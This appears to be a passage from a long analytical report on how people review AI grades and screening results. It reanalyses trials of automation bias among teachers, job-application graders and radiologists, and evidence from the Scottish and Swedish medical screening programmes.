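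A number from a machine can also affect grading when it isn't a grade. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers evaluate the same Chinese course paper with a report from a fictitious AI detector. Teachers gave the paper lower marks when the report listed its AI content as 87% than when it listed 7%. They also rated its language and logical structure lower. Some of the lower marks for originality may have been a reasonable response to apparent evidence of cheating. No group heard the same suspicion from a colleague, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine's warning has more effect on grading than a person's.

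### Deference to the AI, or stricter grading?

The AI label may have made teachers slightly stricter overall. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that teachers deferred to harsh AI grades, and it also fits the averages. If nearly all teachers gave grades between 5 and the fair grade, the average in the harsh version was about 6.6 under the human label and 6.4 under the AI label. In the lenient version, it was about 3.9 and 3.8. Greater strictness would widen the gap from the fair grade in the harsh version, where the fair grade was 8, and narrow it in the lenient version, where it was 2.

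The difference for lenient grades is too uncertain to show whether teachers defer to an AI or grade more strictly whenever one is involved. The distinction matters in practice because a teacher who defers needs help to question the AI's grades, while one who grades more strictly might do so even when the AI's grade is right.

The preregistration, a public plan filed before the experiment, doesn't settle it either. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (December 2024), Goulas and Megalokonomou planned to compare 300 teachers who saw a human label with 300 who saw an AI label. The main question was how close the teachers' grades would be to the first grader's. The entry is only partly public, and the public part doesn't mention separate harsh and lenient versions.

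On that original measure, the effects in the two versions nearly cancel out. The AI label brought teachers' grades about 0.20 points closer to the proposed 5 in the harsh version and moved them about 0.12 points further away in the lenient one. Averaged over both versions, teachers' grades were only about 0.04 points closer to the proposed grade when it was labeled as an AI's than when it was labeled as a colleague's. The label's effect appeared only when the researchers separated the two kinds of error, so it is important to repeat the experiment with that split stated in advance.

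In Zurich, agreement rose sharply when only humans could refuse credit, but the human grades came from teaching assistants whom the machine's scores had not influenced. If harsh AI grades are indeed harder to correct, a reviewer who sees that the machine has refused credit, like a Greek teacher looking at a harsh AI grade, might let more wrong refusals stand.

### Were tech-confident teachers more deferential?

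The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was statistically significant in some groups of teachers and not in others.

| Group | Added distance under the AI label |
|---|---|
| Under 51 | 0.46 |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 |
| Humanities teachers | 0.53 |
| High self-rated technological literacy | 0.49 |

The effect was small and not significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those in science and mathematics, and those with lower technological literacy. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

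The paper itself advises caution about differences between groups because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two groups don't differ significantly. The overall effect was 0.30, so if there were equal numbers of younger and older teachers, an effect of 0.46 among the younger ones would imply roughly 0.14 among the older ones. With about 340 teachers in each half of the harsh sample, chance could account for much of that difference. The researchers also compared teachers by gender, experience, school location and other characteristics, which made it more likely that some differences would stand out by chance.

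The results give schools a reason not to assume that confidence with technology makes someone a better reviewer, but they don't justify choosing older or less confident teachers for the job.

### Did teachers think the AI was competent?

After grading, teachers used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate the first grader's ability, fairness, intent and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the grade. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on the distance from the fair grade came through each rating. They multiplied the label's effect on the rating by the relationship between the rating and that distance.

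In the harsh version, the AI's perceived ability accounted for 0.22 of the 0.30 points (73%) and its perceived responsibility for 0.14 (47%). These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately and the ratings overlap. The researchers conclude that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable.

That conclusion conflicts with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions. Megalokonomou also told Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*) that teachers considered the AI less fair, less competent and less accountable. Yet according to the paper's mediation section, the AI label raised perceived competence in the harsh version.

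A positive product doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because it can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones. Suppose the AI label raises the ability rating by 1 point, and each extra point goes with a distance 0.2 points larger. The product is +0.2. It is also +0.2 if the label lowers the rating by 1 point and each extra point goes with a distance 0.2 points smaller. If teachers did rate the AI as less able, the second case must apply to the harsh version. That would mean teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error uncorrected, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation.

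One possible reason is that some people are generous with all their ratings, giving high marks to the student and high ratings to the grader. In the harsh version, their marks would be closer to 8, so high ratings would go with small distances. In the lenient version, their marks would be further from 2, so high ratings would go with large distances, as the researchers found. The researchers have released the data on individual teachers, so others can test this explanation.

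Megalokonomou's explanation that people read an AI's strictness "as competence" also needs qualifying. Teachers rated the AI's ability closer to the human's in the harsh version, but the paper reports that only their ratings of the human changed between versions. Harshness therefore seems to have narrowed the gap by lowering teachers' opinion of the human rather than raising their opinion of the AI.

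Ratings made after a decision are weak evidence of what caused it. As Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a grade stand has a reason to rate the grader well. The researchers asked for the ratings last so that the questions wouldn't influence the grading, and they call the analysis suggestive.

### How real grading might differ

The list of right and wrong answers let teachers work out the fair grade with simple arithmetic. On a real essay, they would have less to check the proposed grade against, so they would probably correct less of the error. The researchers think the ambiguity of an essay could instead prompt more independent judgment. Two of them are running a larger experiment with Hedier Tajali that could help settle this. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), they planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work, some with an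 AI assistant designed to be systematically harsh. The entry gives no results.

No student would receive the grade, so some teachers may have answered carelessly. Real stakes would probably reduce the error under both labels. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the studies with clear bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The Greek teachers fall between these groups because they were experts doing a familiar task with nothing at stake.

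Every teacher had to type a grade, so correcting the AI's 5 took no more work than repeating it. Grading software often makes it easier to accept a grade than to change it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, and they corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort. That effort would make reviewers who use such software less accurate than the Greek teachers.

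Teachers graded only one exercise, so they had no chance to learn how reliable the grader was. In the Stockholm test, about two-thirds of the routed grades were wrong, so a teacher there would soon learn to be suspicious. A teacher who reviews every grade from a machine that is right 95% of the time sees one error in twenty answers and may stop looking. Long sessions also bring time pressure, whose effect is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, cites some studies in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it.

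The experiment tested only one size of error, three points on a ten-point scale, which is easy to notice. A one-point error does less harm but is easier to accept as a reasonable difference of opinion. The experiment doesn't show what happens near a pass mark, where one point can matter most.

The sample may also have affected the result. The teachers were 49 years old on average, compared with 40 for Greek teachers in general, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2%. If the subgroup results are real, the higher share of doctorates would make the label's effect larger than among typical teachers, and the higher age would make it smaller.

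### Can training help?

Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers to recognise bias and typical AI errors, and involving them in designing grading tools. They also want AI tools to signal competence and accountability, so that teachers will examine AI grades as critically as human ones. But if teachers accept harsh grades because the AI seems competent, as Goulas and colleagues suggest, making it seem more competent could lead teachers to accept more of them.

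*Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a direct test of training designed by the same researchers. It was due to start in March 2026 with 1,200 Greek teachers, half of whom would begin an eight-week course at once while the others waited. In the last three weeks of the course, 300 teachers would learn to find errors and bias in AI output, and another 300 would learn about digital tools without AI. All would grade examples with AI recommendations of varying strictness. The comparison between the two groups of 300 matters most because it separates the effect of training in oversight from that of general familiarity with AI. If everyone saw a harsh error and grades varied as much as in the first experiment, this comparison could reliably detect an improvement of about 0.3 points. The registry entry has no results.

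A trial with physicians suggests that training doesn't fully protect people from an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Correct advice may also have raised the other group's scores, so the difference doesn't isolate the harm from bad advice.

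In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Their training may have helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The cadets also weren't clearly better than the public at accepting correct advice.

Training has to help teachers both reject wrong grades and accept correct ones. All the proposed grades in the Greek experiment were wrong, so a teacher who ignored every proposal would have done very well. In real grading, that teacher would also reject correct grades. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* shows this risk in a related task, classifying exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. When teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time.

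Another experiment could measure both kinds of mistake. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to give teachers no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with a short explanation. Some of the AI grades would be right and others wrong. The group without an AI grade would show how far teachers' own grades differ from the fair grade, and so how much of the error in the first experiment came from anchoring. The researchers hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers, but the registry entry has no results.

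## Trials of showing the human the machine's grade

The Greek teachers all saw a proposed grade before they entered their own. Graders could instead enter a grade first and see the machine's afterwards, or never see it. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, tested both arrangements on real job applications in Ghana, and let GPT-4 grade some applications alone. Unlike most grading researchers, they could also see which grades had picked out people who did well later, because applicants who passed went on to a day of interviews and teaching exercises.

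### 697 applicants for teaching jobs

The employer was a nonprofit that places recent graduates in poor rural schools for two years. In spring 2023, applicants answered six essay questions, and each answer earned 1 to 5 points under a detailed scoring guide. Applicants with at least 18 of the 30 points were invited to the assessment day. There, different assessors scored a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview, without knowing which method had selected each applicant. An average of 50 out of 100 earned a job offer.

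The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups:

- For 194 applicants, only a human's grades counted.
- For 328, a human graded each answer, then saw GPT-4's grade and entered a final one, which counted. For half of these applications, GPT-4 also gave a reason.
- For 175, only GPT-4's grades counted.

GPT-4 gave higher grades than the humans, averaging 3.7 points per answer against their 3.0. The two agreed exactly on only 36% of the 4,182 answers, but two humans who graded the same answers independently agreed on only 44%. When GPT-4 graded answers again, it repeated its own grade about 79% of the time.

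After seeing GPT-4's grade, the human graders changed theirs in 28.5% of the cases where the two differed. They lowered 62% of their grades that were above GPT-4's but raised only 23% of those below it. Because GPT-4's grade was usually the higher one, they raised about twice as many grades as they lowered. Most changes were by a single point, and in 81% of the disagreements the final grade still differed from GPT-4's.

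These graders mostly kept their own grades, whereas automation bias would have led them to accept GPT-4's. They may have stayed independent because they had already committed to a grade. The experiment can't confirm this, since no grader saw GPT-4's grade before giving their own.

### Which grades predicted job offers

| | Humans alone | Humans who then saw GPT-4's grade | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
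| Invited to the assessment day | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Attended it | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted the offer | 15% | 16% | 26% |

Awuah and colleagues found that grading by GPT-4 alone worked best. After adjustment for differences between the groups, it raised the share of applicants hired by 11 percentage points, or 73%, compared with grading by humans alone. Showing humans GPT-4's grades made no statistically significant difference to offers or hires.

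Much of this lead arose because GPT-4 passed 93% of its applicants and so was unlikely to reject a good one. Inviting everybody without reading any essays might have produced as many offers. The nonprofit leaves places unfilled when it finds too few good candidates, so rejecting one by mistake can mean an empty place. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ for an employer with more expensive interviews.

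Of the people GPT-4 let in who attended, 81% earned offers, compared with 77% in the assisted group and 73% in the group that humans graded alone, although differences of this size could be due to chance. That share should have been lower than in the other groups if GPT-4 had simply let in weaker people, so generosity isn't the whole explanation.

GPT-4 also seems to have ranked applicants better than humans did. Among the 50 highest-scoring applicants in each group, those graded by GPT-4 alone were 17 percentage points more likely to get an offer than those graded by humans alone. Among the top ten, the difference was 38 percentage points, but many applicants tied, so the three "top tens" contained 63 people in total. The assisted group fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either group, so it's unclear whether seeing GPT-4's grades improved the humans' ranking.

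Suspicion of chatbot-written essays explains part of the humans' resistance. Detection software classed 45% of the answers as written by a language model. The scoring guide set no penalty for this, but as the graders read more applications, they became harsher on such answers and less willing to adopt GPT-4's grades for them. Their suspicion didn't help the nonprofit. For applications written entirely by a chatbot, the offer rate was about 24 percentage points higher when GPT-4 graded alone than when humans did. Showing the humans GPT-4's grades did not raise the rate.

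The assessment day is a better test than a comparison with another essay grader, because the assessors saw the applicants teach and work with others. But its result is still a human judgment and doesn't show who later taught well.

### Flagging a case without showing the machine's answer

In Ghana, humans saw GPT-4's grades on every kind of answer, but a system that routes work shows people mainly the cases it handles badly. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) examines what to tell people about such cases, using photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether a photo contained an animal. The system deferred to a human on the photos, about 1% of the total, whose scores fell in a range where the model was less reliable than people.

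The researchers chose 80 deferred photos so that the model was right on exactly half, and showed them to 198 people online. Each person saw 20 photos with each type of message.

| Message | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The paper gives exact figures for the top two rows, and the others follow from averages it reports. Bondi and colleagues think that people who knew the machine had deferred expected a difficult photo and concentrated harder. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by timing people.

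The evidence on why the prediction did harm is better. When people saw only the model's prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photos the model got right and fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on photos it got wrong. The same photos tended to be difficult for both people and the model. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could add little. They were often unsure about the photos it got wrong, which made them easier to mislead.

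If these two effects stayed the same for a better model, showing its prediction would help once the model was right on more than 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7) = 63% of the cases people saw. The Stockholm grader was right on only 34.5% of the answers it routed, while the Texas engine matched humans on 72.5% of low-confidence short answers. The break-even point will differ for exams, but to decide whether to show the machine's grade, a school needs to know its accuracy on the routed answers, not just its overall accuracy.

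The benefit of the deferral message may also be smaller in grading. Each person saw the four types of message mixed together, so a photo marked as deferred stood out. A teacher who receives only routed answers would see the same message on every one and might stop noticing it. The researchers don't expect their specific results to hold for all tasks or levels of expertise. Li and colleagues cited the Serengeti result when they designed their short-answer system, but they used grades that people had assigned before the system existed, so they didn't test whether a deferral message improves grading.

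### Which reviewers miss the machine's errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) investigated who overlooks errors and which errors they overlook. Their experiment produced the finding, mentioned in the section on Greece, that people correct less when correcting takes more effort. Online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but presented them as an AI's work. The results cover seven figures per person, four of them wrong.

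Of the 2,784 participants, 1,230 had answered a survey beforehand about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI more favorably missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though skeptics rejected more correct figures. A school that chose skeptical reviewers would therefore gain most on work where the machine is often wrong, as it was in this experiment. Where the machine is nearly always right, unnecessary corrections could outweigh the gain.

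Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, so they missed more errors but made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each figure is correct and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a figure takes no extra work.

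The kind of error made a much larger difference. People caught 82% of misspelled or mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. Misapplying the scoring guide is an error of this last kind. Trained teachers should do better than online workers, but they too will probably catch mistakes in addition more easily than mistakes in interpretation.

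It made no difference whether the most accurate tenth of participants were promised a bonus, or whether the first three figures people saw were all correct or all wrong. The second finding casts some doubt on the previous section's suggestion that a teacher who keeps seeing wrong grades would soon become suspicious. But three figures may be too few for people to learn from, especially if they don't recognise the errors.

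### Teaching assistants who write the feedback themselves

FeedbackWriter, a system for commenting on essays, leaves more of the work to the human. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested it in an economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each of the scoring guide's roughly 35 items, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met the requirement and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can reverse the judgment, and the comment box stays empty until they insert the draft or type a comment.

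Each assistant used FeedbackWriter for one of two assignments and a version without AI suggestions for the other, in random order. With the suggestions, students' scores rose by 23 percentage points between the first and final drafts, compared with 17 points without them. After adjustment, the final drafts scored 5 points higher with the suggestions, or half a standard deviation. The assistants spent about as long grading either way but wrote many more comments with the suggestions. On the first drafts of the second assignment, they averaged about 15 comments per essay with the suggestions and 7.5 without.

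The result may exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-4o also scored the drafts for the study. If it wrongly judged that a student hadn't explained a tax, and the assistant passed the comment on, the student could earn a higher score from the same model by rewriting an explanation that was already fine. The two groups did equally well on a later test, graded by people who didn't know which feedback each student had received. But that comparison adjusted for the quality of the final draft, so it could have hidden learning that came from better revision.

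The assistants reversed 11.3% of GPT-4o's judgments but probably missed some errors. An expert who graded 60 of the essays disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of items. If GPT-4o was wrong equally often on the essays the assistants reviewed, and all their reversals were right, about a quarter of its errors remained.

Several assistants said they would rather the AI be too strict than too lenient. If it marked a requirement as missing, they could look for it in the essay, but if it wrongly marked one as met, they might move on without checking. The Greek teachers also corrected less of the error when the proposed grade was too high than when it was too low.

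On first drafts, assistants reversed 4.7 judgments per essay for the first assignment and 0.7 for the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a more precise scoring guide. Growing trust in the system is an unlikely explanation, because different assistants used it for the second assignment. The trial shows what GPT-4o added to the assistants' work, but since no group received its feedback directly, the effect of having assistants review that feedback is unknown.

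### Four ways to present the same answer

Suppose an answer deserves 3 marks, but the machine gives it 1 because it can't read the last line. The system sends the answer to a human grader, who could see the answer alone, see the machine's grade only after entering their own, see the machine's grade and a reason for it from the start, or see a flag but no grade.

| What the grader sees | Time compared with blind grading | Errors most likely to remain | Main evidence |
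|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | The same | The grader's own | Awuah and colleagues, humans alone |
| The machine's grade, after entering their own | 13–17% longer | The grader's own, if they refuse good advice | Awuah and colleagues, assisted group |
| The machine's grade and a reason, from the start | About the same, with more feedback | Plausible machine errors, especially undeserved credit | Lu and colleagues |
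| Only a flag | Not measured | The grader's own, on difficult work | Bondi and colleagues, with photos |

In blind grading, the machine's grade can't influence the human's. The software can still catch human mistakes by comparing the two afterwards and sending the work to another person if the grades differ widely, as on the GRE.

If the human grades first and then sees the machine's mark, they reread the answer if the marks differ and decide whether to change their own. In Ghana, grading this way took an average of 193 seconds per answer, compared with 170 for blind grading. Over 1,000 answers, that adds about six hours, enough for another human to grade 130 of them blind. The initial grade may also be less careful than a blind one, because graders who knew that GPT-4's grade would follow spent about 10% less time before entering their own.

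The effect of this extra look on accuracy depends on how good the machine is. Suppose humans grade 850 of 1,000 routed answers correctly, the machine grades 700 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The humans are right and the machine wrong on 0.85 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 255 answers, while the machine is right and the humans wrong on 0.15 × 0.70 × 1,000 = 105. If the humans adopted the machine's mark equally often in both cases, they would spoil more than twice as many marks as they corrected. The extra look would improve accuracy only if they were more than about 2.4 times as likely to switch when they were wrong as when they were right.

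If the machine instead graded 940 answers correctly, the two numbers would be 51 and 141, and even careless switching would help. But the answers a system sends to a human are usually the ones the machine grades least accurately, which favors hiding the machine's grade.

Showing the human a reason with the grade from the start can make an error easier to check. A grader who reads "1 mark, no conclusion given" can look for the conclusion and may find it in the last line. But a reason can also make a wrong grade more persuasive. Awuah and colleagues found that graders in Ghana who saw GPT-4's reasons followed its grades more often, but only on essays that applicants had written themselves. They didn't report whether the reasons helped graders tell its right grades from its wrong ones. Goulas and colleagues registered a trial of explanations in 2025 that could show this, but its registry entry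 has no results. Wrong AI suggestions also mislead radiologists who read mammograms, so expertise doesn't remove the risk.

A grader who sees only a flag knows that the answer is difficult but not what grade the machine gave it. The flag adds almost nothing to read, though it may lead the grader to spend longer on the answer. A flag could also give the reason for the difficulty without revealing the grade. GPT-6 Astra already gives reasons such as illegible writing when it flags work on the Zurich exam. None of these trials tested flags with reasons, but a note that the last line is hard to read would direct the grader to the machine's mistake without suggesting a mark of 1.

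## Medical screening: software clears the low-risk images

In Ghana, a day of interviews and teaching exercises gave a partial check on the essay grades. Medical screening offers a stronger check, because a disease that a radiologist or program misses often causes symptoms later or turns up at the next screening. Researchers can therefore compare a reading with what happened to the patient, not just with another person's reading.

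Breast screening checks for missed cancers by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, but this check isn't perfect. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier images of 119 such cancers from a Swiss programme. They saw signs of cancer in 37. In a similar review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed eight as missed and another ten as showing faint but significant signs. So most interval cancers aren't reading errors. A randomised trial can still compare interval cancers between groups, because both groups should have about the same number that nobody could have seen.

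### Eye photographs in Scotland

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, has no early symptoms but can lead to blindness, so Scotland regularly invites people with diabetes aged 12 and over to have their eyes photographed. Since 2011, a program called the autograder has sorted out the photographs that show no disease, and trained graders read the rest.

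Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, describe the steps:

1. The program checks that each photograph shows the right part of the retina and that small blood vessels are visible.
2. If the photographs of both eyes are good enough, it looks for small dark dots, which are tiny bulges in the vessels or spots of blood.
3. If it finds such dots, or if a photograph is poor, a human grades the patient's images.
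4. Otherwise it records no disease, and the patient returns for the next routine screening.

The program can only clear patients, not refer them to a specialist. Similarly, the machine in one of the Zurich rules could give credit but not refuse it.

Before Scotland adopted the program, Fleming and colleagues ran it on photographs of 33,535 patients in Glasgow and Fife that people had already graded. It would have cleared 12,185 of the patients, or 36.3%. The human graders had marked 127 of those for a specialist, a six-month recheck or another kind of examination, so seven senior ophthalmologists regraded these cases. At least five of the seven thought that 37 patients needed such follow-up. At most two thought so for another 63, which supports clearing them. The ophthalmologists were divided on the other 27, and all seven gave the same grade in only 20 of the 127 cases.

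The 37 patients the program missed were 0.3% of those it cleared. Thirty-one had signs of disease near the centre of the retina that called for a specialist, three had milder signs there, and three had photographs too poor to grade. The program flagged all 697 patients with moderate or severe retinopathy elsewhere in the eye. In another Scottish study, only 13.2% of patients with signs like those of the 31 later had laser treatment, so perhaps four of the 31 would have needed it.

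The audit covered only the program's misses, not those of the human graders. An earlier study of 6,722 patients in Grampian had compared the program and the graders with a reference grading. Of 330 patients with more than mild disease, the program flagged 323 and the graders 327. For retinopathy of any severity, the program detected 90.5% of cases and the graders 86.5%.

### What a missed case costs

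*Costs and consequences of autograding* (2013) estimated that automated grading would find between 54 and 123 fewer patients in need of referral than manual grading. It would save about £210,000 in total, which is £3,834 per missed case if 54 are missed and £1,727 if 123 are. By the opening section's cost rule, dropping the human reading makes sense only if a missed case does less harm than the money saved could prevent. The study estimated that manual grading costs between £25,676 and £267,115 for each extra year of life in full health, and concluded that the program was likely to be cost-effective.

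A miss usually only delayed detection, because patients were screened again a year later. The current scheme weakens that protection. *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025) sets a 24-month wait for patients with two clear results, while those with mild retinopathy still return after 12 months. In the audit, the program cleared 1,286 of the 7,964 patients with mild retinopathy. These errors made no difference when both groups returned every year, but now two in a row can postpone a patient's next screening by a year.

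Taking more photographs of each eye reduces missed cases but gives human graders more work. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* tested the same software on 8,271 people in South London. With one view of each eye, it flagged 578 of 587 patients who needed referral and cleared 38% of everyone screened. With two views, it flagged 583 and cleared 30%. Human graders would have had to read the images of 688 more patients to find those five additional cases, about 138 per case.

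### The Scottish programme today

The Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Service's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2019) states that the autograder handled about 600 patients a day and cleared about 44% of examinations. The programme's standards at the time called for a senior grader to check at least 500 randomly chosen patients per human grader each year. Staff were also to review the earlier screenings of anyone who developed serious retinopathy. The service also tested its human graders twice a year and reported the autograder's performance alongside theirs.

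Scotland still uses the program. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) requires health boards to maintain approved image-grading software, though it doesn't name the autograder. A possible successor based on deep learning would save more work. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, tested one on 11 years of Scottish images. It would have cleared 56% of screenings and left the rest to human graders. It missed 348 (1.5%) of the 22,948 screenings that showed disease needing referral.

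The rest of the UK relies on human graders. The UK National Screening Committee consulted on a new review of the evidence from May to 3 August 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye screening programme*, 2026). The committee did not yet recommend automated grading. The review concluded that some programs are as good as the first human grader and could be tried in real services. Most programs find severe disease as well as people do but are worse at recognising healthy eyes. This limits the saving, because a human has to check the images of every healthy eye that the software flags.

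Some programs may also work less well for certain ethnic or age groups. Fleming and colleagues found no significant difference between ethnic groups in Scotland, but only 16 of the Afro-Caribbean patients in their audit needed prompt follow-up, too few to detect a difference.

*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) describes how England checks its human graders. A second grader, who doesn't see the first grade, reads every image in which the first grader found disease and 10% of those the first grader found clear. The paper proposes replacing the first grader with software and keeping the 10% check. In the Scottish audit, a 10% check would have required about 1,200 extra readings and found about four of the 37 misses.

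### The MASAI trial: one radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need both. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal proportions to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

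The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists to see, as The ASCO Post describes in *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. Because a human still read every image, this approach could reduce the number of readings by at most half compared with having two radiologists read each one. The actual reduction was 44%, which implies that about 88% of the mammograms had a single reader.

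| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found, out of all those found at screening or in the interval after it. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared. False alarms didn't increase. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that they affected 1.5% of each group among the first 80,033 women.

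The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise by 20% or more with fewer readings, and they didn't. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. Because that range includes 1, the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

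The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the number of interval cancers had not changed, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. The remaining 60 or so extra cancers might have turned up at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the second less likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening would be a better test, because if the AI group's extra cancers were just found earlier, the other group should have more cancers in that round.

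### Why a human still reads the low scores

The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* suggests what would happen if the software cleared low-scoring mammograms alone, as the Scottish program does with eye images. It tested the version of the software that MASAI used and a newer one. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 87.1% got a score of 10 from the older version and 93.5% from the newer one. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, the older version would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. By comparison, the Scottish program missed about one in 50 of the patients who needed a specialist.

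MASAI tested two changes together, the assignment of readers and the marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed. The marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers, while the assignment reduced the number of readings. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, separated the two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. The AI could therefore add cases for discussion, but it couldn't cause a radiologist to get a first reading wrong.

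### Radiologists with deliberately wrong advice

Good average results can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists with different amounts of experience rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. An AI supposedly suggested a rating for each one, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the results:

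| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | about 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | about 80% | 45.5% |

This effect is much larger than the AI label's effect on the Greek teachers, though the two experiments measured different things. Part of the 35 to 60 point drop probably comes from correct suggestions raising accuracy above what the radiologists would have reached alone, rather than from bad advice lowering it. Some wrong ratings also wouldn't change a patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a later simulation with trainees, treats ratings of 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean benign, and 4 and 5 as equivalent because both point to cancer.

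Experience matters most where the AI is often wrong. If its suggestions are right 90% of the time, these figures give an overall accuracy of 74% for inexperienced radiologists and 77% for very experienced ones. If its suggestions are right only half the time, as they may be on the cases a system routes to people, accuracy falls to 50% and 63%. An organisation with few experts should therefore assign them those cases.

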